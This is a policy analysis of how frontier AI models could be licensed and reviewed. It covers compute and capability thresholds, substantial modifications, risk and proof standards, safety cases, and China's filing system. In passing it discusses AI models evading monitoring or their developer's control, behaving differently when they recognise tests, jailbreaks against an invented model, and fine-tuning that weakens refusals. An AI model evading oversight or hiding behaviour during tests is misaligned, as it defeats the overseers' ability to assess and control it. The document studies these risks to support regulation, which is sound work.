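The White House order avoids this by testing what a model can do, so a small model with exceptional hacking skill could qualify. But it measures only cyber skill, so a model that was useless for hacking but good at designing pathogens could pass unnoticed. The voluntary framework built on the order is narrower. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", and doesn't clearly define either phrase. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open models. The order's benchmark can also cover too much, because finding a software flaw takes similar skill whether the user means to exploit it or repair it. A model offered only to security teams could score as high as one offered to everybody.

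Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capability tests also give a developer a reason not to look for dangerous results, if those results would bring it under regulation. Secrecy makes planning harder too. The government shares the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). De Mooy recommends keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold, as export controls on encryption did by stating the key length that required a licence.

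China's draft export controls, which apply to transfers abroad and not to release at home, add two measures, parameter count and leaderboard rank. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. A ranking threshold moves with the frontier, so it needs no updating. But it always covers ten models, however many are dangerous, and a developer's rank depends on what its rivals release.

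The computing and capability tests would work better in sequence. Developers already know roughly how much computing power they have used, so the regulator could use a fairly low computing threshold to decide who must run capability tests and report the results. It could then use those results to decide who needs permission. Small, efficient models could fall below the threshold, so the rules would still need another way to cover them, such as letting the regulator name a model that outside researchers had found to be dangerous.

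### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer makes a substantial modification when it significantly changes how it deploys a model and the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, broadly, that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill gives three examples of substantial modifications: letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights, and adding a feature.

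The definition is circular because a change counts if it calls for a new assessment, but the developer needs to know whether the change counts to know whether to assess it. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria, which would largely determine which changes count. The definition also concerns deployment and does not mention retraining. A retrained model might count as "new", which would bring the same duties, but the bill does not define that word.

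Even in a clear case, the developer would not need approval, but it would have to publish a report on the changed model, including any risk assessments, by the day of release. For a very large developer, the department could also order a new assessment, and if the licensed auditor concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this.

A separate rule covers models made from other models, but only when the Commerce Secretary has issued an emergency order suspending or restricting the original. Unless it says otherwise, the order also covers any version made by changing the original's weights, including by fine-tuning them, compressing them or merging them with another model's. It also covers models developed after the order and trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without this rule,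 a developer could briefly retrain a suspended model and release it under another name.

The rule covers models more broadly than it covers people. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It does not bind an unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights.

### Hard cases

Two products can use the same model weights with different safeguards, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. The regulator can use the same capability tests for both, but it has to test each set of safeguards. Giving each product its own permission, based partly on shared evidence, would fit this better than one permission for both. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could treat such products differently, since the Secretary may limit an order to particular users or channels, or to deployments that lack specified safeguards.

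Suppose next that Northlake replaces Heron's classifier after release. All three of the bill's examples add something to a deployment, and none removes a protection, so it is unclear whether a weaker classifier would count. It should, because the permission rested on test results that no longer describe the product. But not every change should need approval, because that would delay urgent repairs. The permission could instead set a standard that any classifier has to meet, and let Northlake install a new one after repeating the test. The test would need to be large enough to detect a real difference. Heron's original 2 successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so 4 successes in a retest would not show that the new classifier was worse.

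Fine-tuning by customers produces too many versions for a regulator to approve one by one. The FRONTIER Act treats the launch of a fine-tuning service as a possible substantial modification, which at least places the duty on a company that can screen customers' data and test the results. The Act counts both the original training and later training by "the developer" towards its computing total, but does not settle whether a customer who adds a little training to somebody else's frontier model also becomes a frontier developer. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's proposal, would require a licence for applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they brought no significant gain in capability. This would also automatically approve applications whose fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals without making it more capable.

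Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is harder to police. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of doing this without permission. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. A distilled model has its own weights and may have none of the original's safeguards, so it needs its own assessment. But the computing power used to train the original does not count towards the distilled model's total, so that total may stay below 10<sup>26</sup>. The bill's rule on derived models would help only after an emergency order, and officials would need the training records to prove that the original's outputs made up a substantial part of the training data. Even then, the order would not bind an unconnected company.

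A model that never leaves the company needs no permission under a system that licenses deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that privately uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The US order helps little here because it provides for government access in the weeks before a model goes to outside partners. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Licensed auditors would have to examine internal use at very large developers, and an emergency order could stop it, but no official would have to approve it beforehand. Licensing the developer has its clearest advantage for internal use, because there is no release at which to check the model.

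The last case is a new tool for an approved model. Adding a feature is one of the bill's examples, but "feature" covers both a calculator and the ability to run commands on a customer's servers. The regulator can ask whether the old tests covered what the model can now do, as it did when Northlake wanted Heron to work unattended. Customers can also build such tools themselves and connect them through the programming interface. Northlake has then changed nothing, so it has no modification to report. Controlling this would require the original permission to limit what customers may connect to Heron, and Northlake to watch for customers who ignore the limit.

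## How safe a model must be, and who has to show it

When the auditor's jailbreaks still worked on Heron in 2 of 200 attempts, the imaginary regulator had to decide whether that was safe enough. A law could require it to apply a fixed ceiling on risk, to judge whether the model's benefits outweigh its risks, to judge whether the model adds much to the risk from models already on sale, or to check only whether Northlake followed its own safety framework. The same model can pass some of these tests and fail others. The law must also settle who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for frontier models.

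### A ceiling on risk

Under American guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner is acceptable only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers cannot yet make that calculation for a frontier model, so developers define their risk limits mostly by what a model can do.

OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* not to deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, though it does not quantify those levels. It sorts models into tiers by capability. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 did.

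MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence to end in disaster, challenges developers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* to publish the probabilities behind their confidence. Developers mostly describe risk in words instead. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment, Anthropic raised its grade for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A regulator that capped this risk at 1% could not tell from either grade whether the model met the limit.

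A ceiling on risk also ignores what society loses when a regulator refuses a permit. Libus, an energy lawyer, says the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission insists on eliminating even the most remote risks and gives no credit for the benefits of new reactors. Refusing a reactor may keep a coal plant running, just as refusing an AI model may leave software flaws unrepaired. But a ceiling protects people who bear the risk and get none of the benefit, and a developer cannot get around it with an optimistic forecast of how useful its model will be.

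### Weighing benefits against risks

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House, uses a balancing test. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as "risk mitigation adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" in commerce "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The reviewer must consider the probability and magnitude of both the benefits and the risk.

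A licensed auditor would therefore have to estimate how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe with its safeguards in place, and how bad that catastrophe would be. The auditor would also need a forecast of the model's benefits, which few security testers know how to make, and a way to compare deaths with dollars. Some of those benefits would arise without the model, because customers can often use another one instead, and the bill does not specify whether to subtract them. The bill counts all of a model's benefits but only its catastrophic risks, so thousands of small frauds would not affect the result.

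Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), similarly requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has about four pages on the benefits of the company operating as a frontier AI developer, and less than a page on the final weighing of benefits against risks.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the estimates, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each month without a new model costs society $400 million in lost benefits, and a serious failure would cost $40 billion. A month's delay then breaks even if it cuts the probability of failure by one percentage point, since 1% of $40 billion is $400 million. Now suppose a month-long audit lowers the probability from 3% to 1.5%, because the auditor may find flaws that the developer then repairs. The audit prevents an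 expected loss of $600 million, $200 million more than the delay costs.

Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, however, a reviewer would have no reason to ask for that month. If the model stays on sale for a year, its benefits are $4.8 billion, while the expected loss without the audit is $1.2 billion. The benefits would outweigh the risk at any probability of failure below 12%. Because the definition compares total benefits with total risk, a very useful model can pass despite a danger its developer could have removed cheaply. Under a better test, the reviewer would also ask whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

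In practice nobody would know that the probability was 3%. Suppose it could be either 0.3% or 30%, and that the audit halves it in each case.

| Probability of failure without the audit | Expected loss the audit prevents | Gain or loss after a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $60 million | $340 million loss |
| 3% | $600 million | $200 million gain |
| 30% | $6 billion | $5.6 billion gain |

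The delay is worth its cost only if the starting probability is above 2%, and the evidence cannot show whether it is. Averaging the three probabilities gives an answer that depends on how a regulator weights them. If all three are considered equally likely, the average is 11.1% and the audit is worth about $2.2 billion. If the lowest is given a 90% chance of being right, the middle one 9% and the highest 1%, the average is 0.84% and the audit is worth only $168 million, less than the delay costs. The cost of a failure may be just as uncertain. If it were $4 trillion, reducing the probability of failure by a hundredth of a percentage point would justify the month's delay.

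### Which harms count as catastrophic

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident is only part of its definition. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the incident must involve the model in one of three ways:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
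- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

State laws use similar numbers. CSIS found that California lowered the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 in its final text, and that New York and Illinois later did the same.

The words "single incident" exclude many harms. If criminals used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 small firms, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might well treat the thefts as 10,000 separate incidents. Suicides after long conversations with a chatbot also happen one at a time. Election manipulation and discrimination normally fall outside the bill's list. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, falls in share prices, and information that people could find in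 much the same form without an AI model.

The definition has no higher category for worse harms, so both an accident that seriously injures 51 people and a pandemic count as catastrophic. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A company and a regulator could therefore both call a model's catastrophic risk low and mean different things.

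The EU's AI Act uses a broader concept, systemic risk, which has no minimum death toll and includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. CSIS reports that the EU's code of practice for developers covers the same dangers as American laws, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers must also report an incident that kills one person or seriously harms the environment. OpenAI, which has to satisfy both California and the EU, uses the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion but also covers harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

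OpenAI has a point, which suggests that the two definitions should be used for different decisions. Tests can show before release that a model helps novices make a weapon, but they can hardly show that it will sway an election. The narrow American list is therefore more useful for deciding whether to grant permission, and the European one for monitoring and reporting afterwards. The FRONTIER Act already has wider rules for reporting than for intervention. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that developers must report four kinds of incident, three of which need not have harmed anyone, while the government can act only on large events.

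### Comparison with models already on sale

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Developers can usually measure it more easily than total risk, for instance by comparing how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, uses marginal risk to decide which dangers a safety framework should cover. It says frameworks are most useful where a model does more than replace existing tools with something equally effective.

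The baseline matters more than the method. OpenAI's baseline, the tools of 2021, is fixed, but a baseline of rivals' current models changes whenever a rival releases a new one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 developers with safety frameworks allowed for comparison with competitors. OpenAI, for example, could relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It would first have to conclude that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to bring its own models' risk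 down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

This standard appeals to regulators because it treats rival companies alike. If one company already sells a model that helps novices write attack software, refusing permission for an equally capable model from a second company may do little to stop attackers, and it protects the first company from competition. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it said that other models also had the capabilities that had led the government to suspend Anthropic's.

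But a second model often does add risk. Williams and colleagues point out that it adds none only if attackers know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because a second model with poor safeguards exposes more users. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be almost 2%. *Marginal risk is BS*, an online essay, adds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each contributes, on average, between a tenth and a third of the total risk.

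Small increases also accumulate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator approves any model that raises the total risk by no more than 10%. If five developers each released four models in a year, they could multiply the risk by nearly seven without breaking the rule. Williams and colleagues also describe how risk could rise faster, if one careless release led every other developer to weaken its safeguards at once.

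Unlike Anthropic, a regulator can require stronger safeguards from all the companies it regulates. If it finds a dangerous model on sale, it can act against that model instead of approving another one like it. The argument from rivals remains strong mainly for foreign models and published weights, which the regulator may be unable to control.

Comparison can also favour safety if the regulator picks a safe model as the baseline. According to CSIS, the EU's code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough. Williams and colleagues describe a principle used by European transport regulators that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

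### The developer's own framework

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of large developers would check only whether they had substantially complied with their own safety frameworks. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, notes that this takes much less work than judging whether a framework is good. The bill requires that second judgement only for very large developers.

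The weakness of this standard is that the developer writes the rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some made only minor changes, but the first dropped the company's promise about its own models' risk. Under the bill, a developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days, but it would not need anyone's agreement. The bill would also fine developers for breaking their frameworks, which would give them a reason to promise less.

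The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but these could cover all the right topics and still set too low a standard of safety. METR (2025) published a template based mainly on the EU's code, but warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is nearly true of the FRONTIER Act, even for the largest companies. A licensed auditor would judge whether such a company's safeguards were adequate and recommend fixes, and the company would have to respond. The bill does not expressly require the company to make them, although the Commerce Department could write rules that make some of them compulsory.

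### Who has to show it

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a law allows at most 1% of jailbreak attempts to succeed, and an auditor makes 200 attempts that all fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer required to prove compliance would not yet have done so, and a regulator required to prove a violation would be unable to. If another 100 attempts also failed, that would be enough to show compliance at the same confidence level. The developer has a reason to pay for those extra attempts if it bears the burden of proof, but otherwise it may prefer a small test.

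In the example of the month's delay, nobody could have established whether the risk was above 2%, even with more testing, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose.

American chemicals law long put the burden of proof on the government. Cecot (2023) describes how a federal appeals court struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos because it was not satisfied with the agency's analysis. Congress had told the agency to consider benefits and costs and to choose the "least burdensome" approach. LawAI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) describes a related bias in how the White House reviews regulation. White House staff examine the costs and benefits of proposed rules, but not of decisions to do nothing.

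Putting the burden of proof on developers creates a different problem, because a developer may be unable to prove that a safe model is safe. Anthropic (2026) says that it is becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessment is more subjective than it would like. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. This conclusion did not establish that the models were dangerous, so an authority could have used it to refuse permission if Anthropic had the burden of proof, but not to justify a ban if the authority had to prove danger.

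A regulator that demanded certainty would refuse nearly every advanced model, so the law also has to set how much proof is enough. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety and that third parties judge it. This standard is sensible for a first permission because the developer has the model, the records and the money for tests, and no customers yet depend on the product.

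The developer should also bear the burden of proof at renewal, though it should not have to prove everything again. It can show that experience since release supports the original findings, and explain any incidents that do not fit them. Customers may rely on the model by then, so the existing permission should normally continue while the regulator decides.

The regulator should have to produce evidence to suspend or revoke permission, since otherwise it could shut down a company's product on a hunch. Good grounds for suspicion should be enough to suspend a model for a few weeks, but revocation should require proof of a serious danger or breach. Once the regulator has shown a serious failure, the developer should have to show that its repair works, as the driverless car company Cruise had to do before California would restore its permits.

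The FRONTIER Act keeps the burden of proof on the government even for an emergency order against a model. At a hearing, the Commerce Secretary would have to demonstrate that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk, so if the evidence stayed inconclusive, the model could return to the market. This is consistent with the rest of the bill, which doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. In a licensing system, the same rule would let a model return after a serious failure with weaker evidence of safety than its developer had needed to release it.

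## Reviewing a developer's documents

A developer that has to show its model is safe starts by handing over documents. They are the cheapest evidence a regulator can get, and under several current laws they are nearly the only evidence it gets. A careful reader can find gaps, contradictions and bad reasoning in them, but has to take most of the facts on trust.

### What a reviewer receives

A safety framework sets out which dangers the developer promises to test for, which results would worry it and what it would then do. It contains no evidence about a specific model. It becomes useful later, when the reviewer can compare what the developer did with what it promised. The evidence about a model at release is in its system card, which describes the tests, their results and the safeguards.

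A risk report covers the company as a whole. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic organised its August 2026 report by type of risk and set out the relevant models, their capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the overall level of risk. The report also covered an unreleased model, "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. System cards accompany releases, so a reviewer who read only those would have missed Model 2.

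A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author starts with a claim specific enough that evidence could disprove it, divides it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and lists the assumptions. For Heron, the invented model from earlier, the main claim might be that hosted access will not enable novices to carry out cyberattacks. Northlake has to support this claim by arguing that the classifier blocks most jailbreaks and that its staff will cut off users who keep trying. It cannot argue that Heron lacks the skill, because the auditor got the model to produce attack code.

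Laying out the argument this way shows how much depends on the monitoring. The auditor's jailbreaks succeeded in 2 of 200 attempts, or 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts a user can make before Northlake closes the account.

British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, but the method can fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the hazard that destroyed it. A reviewer of an AI safety case should look for signs that the developer searched for evidence against its own claim.

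### Tracing one claim

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes a short argument about alignment risk, the risk of catastrophe from a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties and was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had assessed as very low. In effect, Anthropic justified Opus 5 by its similarity to a model it had already judged acceptable.

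To check this, a reviewer has to read the earlier system card, which covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its summary originally described the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. The same day it corrected its account of the BenchCAD test, which had described a grading change not yet in place for the runs whose scores were published. Both errors look like honest mistakes, and Anthropic disclosed them. A reader could have caught the first by comparing the two passages, but would have needed the test records to catch the second.

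The comparison between the models also has a weak point, because a model that is no more capable overall may still be better at one dangerous task. The reviewer would therefore want separate results for the abilities that matter most to alignment risk, such as evading monitoring.

Both assessments rest on the assumption that the models behave in tests much as they do elsewhere, and that the tests would expose a dangerous tendency if there were one. This assumption soon became harder to rely on. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low because it had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Opus 5 may have been as safe as Fable 5, but within weeks that comparison had become less reassuring.

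Documents also go out of date. thezvi notes that the August risk report covered events up to 15 July, nine days before the date on the Opus 5 card, and says that a month's delay now seems long.

A reviewer can learn this much from reading the developer's documents. To go further, the reviewer would need to know how many test runs the developer left out, what the model did in them, and whether it showed signs of recognising the tests. Finding out requires the transcripts or new tests.

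### What laws require developers to write

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a safety case. Developers sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must send the EU AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market, but it does not have to wait for the office to approve the report. The report must describe the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If something later materially weakens the justification, the developer must update the report. Under such a rule, a change like Anthropic's new assessment would be a reason to reopen the argument for Opus 5.

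California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. Large developers must also publish their safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about that risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. According to CSIS, both laws require a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, but neither requires it to use one. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Unlike most of the frameworks CSIS compared, it has no whistleblower protections. This is a serious omission in a law that relies on documents, because employees are often the only people who know that a document is false.

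The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Much of the report is product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The important part is a list of the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its safety framework, with their results and the extent of any outside involvement. But only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller company that lacks one could comply while reporting no risk assessments.

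Developers could redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms". That last category could cover much of what an outside reader would want to know about the safeguards. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted information for five years and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. California requires developers to keep the redacted information but not to send it to the state, so the federal rule would be an improvement for official reviewers, though not for the public. A developer that deployed the model confidentially for security reasons could also postpone publication, provided it sent the department the report by the time of deployment.

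The bill would prohibit a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in a transparency report or conveying a false impression about anything the report must cover. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could sue for the penalty and for a court order. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances would be exempt, so Anthropic's slip over BenchCAD would probably go unpunished. The exemption is sensible, because a developer that feared a fine for every error would publish less and correct fewer mistakes. However, officials would have to prove what the company knew, usually by obtaining its internal messages. The rule applies only to transparency reports, although other federal law already makes it a crime to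 lie to the government.

### Why the annual disclosure statement is not a licence

The FRONTIER Act also provides that a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains nothing about the model, although the requirement sounds like a licence. The developer lists its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and pays a fee. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, while a publicly traded one need only list owners of 50% or more. The developer renews the statement every year, or sooner if the information changes materially or the developer transfers ownership of a model.

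The provision sets no safety standard and does not let officials reject a complete statement because they think a model is dangerous. The developer only has to file and pay, so the statement is a registration. The penalty for operating without registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The main benefit is that the government would know which large developers exist, who owns them and whom to call in an emergency.

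### China's filing system

China has the only large working system in which a regulator reviews documents and tests a generative AI service before the public can use it. The system began with a much lighter requirement, in rules from March 2022, that companies register their recommendation algorithms within ten working days after launch. The 2023 rules for generative AI use almost the same wording, but officials added a stricter procedure.

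Providers must file if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which in practice includes ordinary chatbots and image generators offered to the mainland public. A company whose product directly calls a filed model registers the product with the local cyberspace office instead. According to Mondaq, such a company can write its own prompts or connect the model to a collection of documents without having to file, but it may have to file if it retrains the model substantially and controls the result. No rule sets how much retraining triggers filing, so the company has to consider whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed materially and who is responsible for its answers. A company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public must normally file. Tools that a company provides only to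 its own staff are generally exempt.

Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes China's procedure, drawing on official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers. The applicant submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace authority can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, used outside agencies for the testing. If officials are dissatisfied, the company retrains the model and submits it again, sometimes several times.

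Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Lawyers told Angela Huyue Zhang that many companies merely registered their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. The interviews support Sheehan's view for services offered to the public, because the authorities could keep a product offline. The licence is unusual, however, because officials rarely refuse anyone outright. Applicants that do not pass keep adjusting their models, and the government publishes only the successful applications, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

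The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and explains how to carry out the self-assessment. It lists 31 risks: eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful output in sensitive services such as medicine. The developer builds three banks of questions and tests the model on samples from them.

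| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of them |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

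The limit on refusals is a good idea, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every sensitive topic. The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes unsuitable answers, so it is less lenient than it looks. It would still be far too low for a test of whether a model helps with weapons, where one harmful answer in ten could be disastrous.

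The standard also requires developers to reject a training data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must manually check at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable. They must also update the question banks at least monthly and repeat their own assessment after an important model update.

The obvious weakness of the self-assessment is that the developer both writes the test and marks it. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* pointed out that the previous version also left the required tests to the developer. The current standard suggests training the model with a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. If the same questions appear in the self-assessment, a pass may show only that the model has learned them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Its American translators thought it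 unclear whether the authorities could enforce the stricter parts. Some applicants also pay outsiders to help with the paperwork. The reporter for ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* posed as a student startup and found online sellers willing to discuss a filing, at prices that seemed negotiable. Buying such help is not fraud in itself, but it makes a well-written file weaker evidence of a careful developer. The regulator's own testing is therefore the most valuable part of the system.

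The system has grown quickly. Bit Wise reports that the regulator counted 190 filed models in August 2024. By the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, as well as 955 registered applications. The Cyberspace Administration of China added 133 filed services in September and October 2026, more than two a day. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering a thorough review only for riskier models. At the present rate, it would need a large staff or considerable outside help to test each service in depth.

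Companies that skip the procedure risk losing their product. In April 2026 the regulator began a national campaign against misuse of AI, with failure to file among its first targets. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* reports that officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the first phase. That total also includes products with weak content filters or missing labels on AI-generated material, so it is not a count of unfiled products. Huawei added a check for filings to its app store, which may enforce the rule more efficiently than searching for offenders. Mondaq describes a company that assumed its supplier's filing covered its own product. Local officials disagreed and told it to complete the procedure.

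The filing system mainly targets harmful or politically unacceptable content. None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The entries for illegal content and danger to health would probably cover instructions for making a nerve agent, but the tests grade a model's answers to questions, not how much it could help a skilled attacker or what it does when it works unattended. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translation of the standard's 2024 predecessor, does mention long-term risks. The filing system also leaves out models that a developer uses internally, as do other systems that control only deployment.

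These are limits on what officials look for, and officials could change them without designing a new system. The regulator already gets access before launch and can delay a service until it is satisfied. It could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the same procedure, although it would need different experts and much more time for each model.

### Completeness and accuracy

Researchers have begun to grade safety documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, scores each framework on a list of criteria. It gives 0% if the developer never mentions a subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps. A regulator could use a similar scale to send back an application that lacks detail before spending money on tests.

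*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) grades the documentation of individual models and gives safety information more weight than technical details. Safety evaluations count for 25% of the score, critical risks for 20% and training data for 15%. Measures to reduce risk count for only 4%, the same as child safety evaluations alone. A developer could say nothing about its safeguards and still score 96%, even though in Heron's case the safeguards decided whether the regulator granted permission. A licensing authority would need different weights, or a rule that some omissions disqualify a developer whatever its total score.

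Both methods measure how much a developer discloses, so a detailed but false statement can score as well as an accurate one. A developer can also raise its score by writing more without making its model any safer. For example, Anthropic's original description of the BenchCAD grading was wrong, but it would not have lost points for the error under either method.

Chinese police came closer to checking accuracy in 2026, when they inspected AI models and services that had already completed filing or registration. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). Some companies' practices differed significantly from their written policies. One leading developer had left the qualifications and training of its outsourced data labellers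 entirely to suppliers, although the national standard requires providers to train and assess labellers. The published figures don't include how serious most of the problems were or how the police chose the companies, so the rate may not be typical of the industry.

The police ministry concluded that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). It also warned companies that a policy they cannot prove they followed is worthless in an inspection and may count as evidence of mismanagement. A reviewer of frontier models could apply the same rule by asking for the dated record behind each important statement, such as the test log for a score or the record of account closures for a claim about monitoring.

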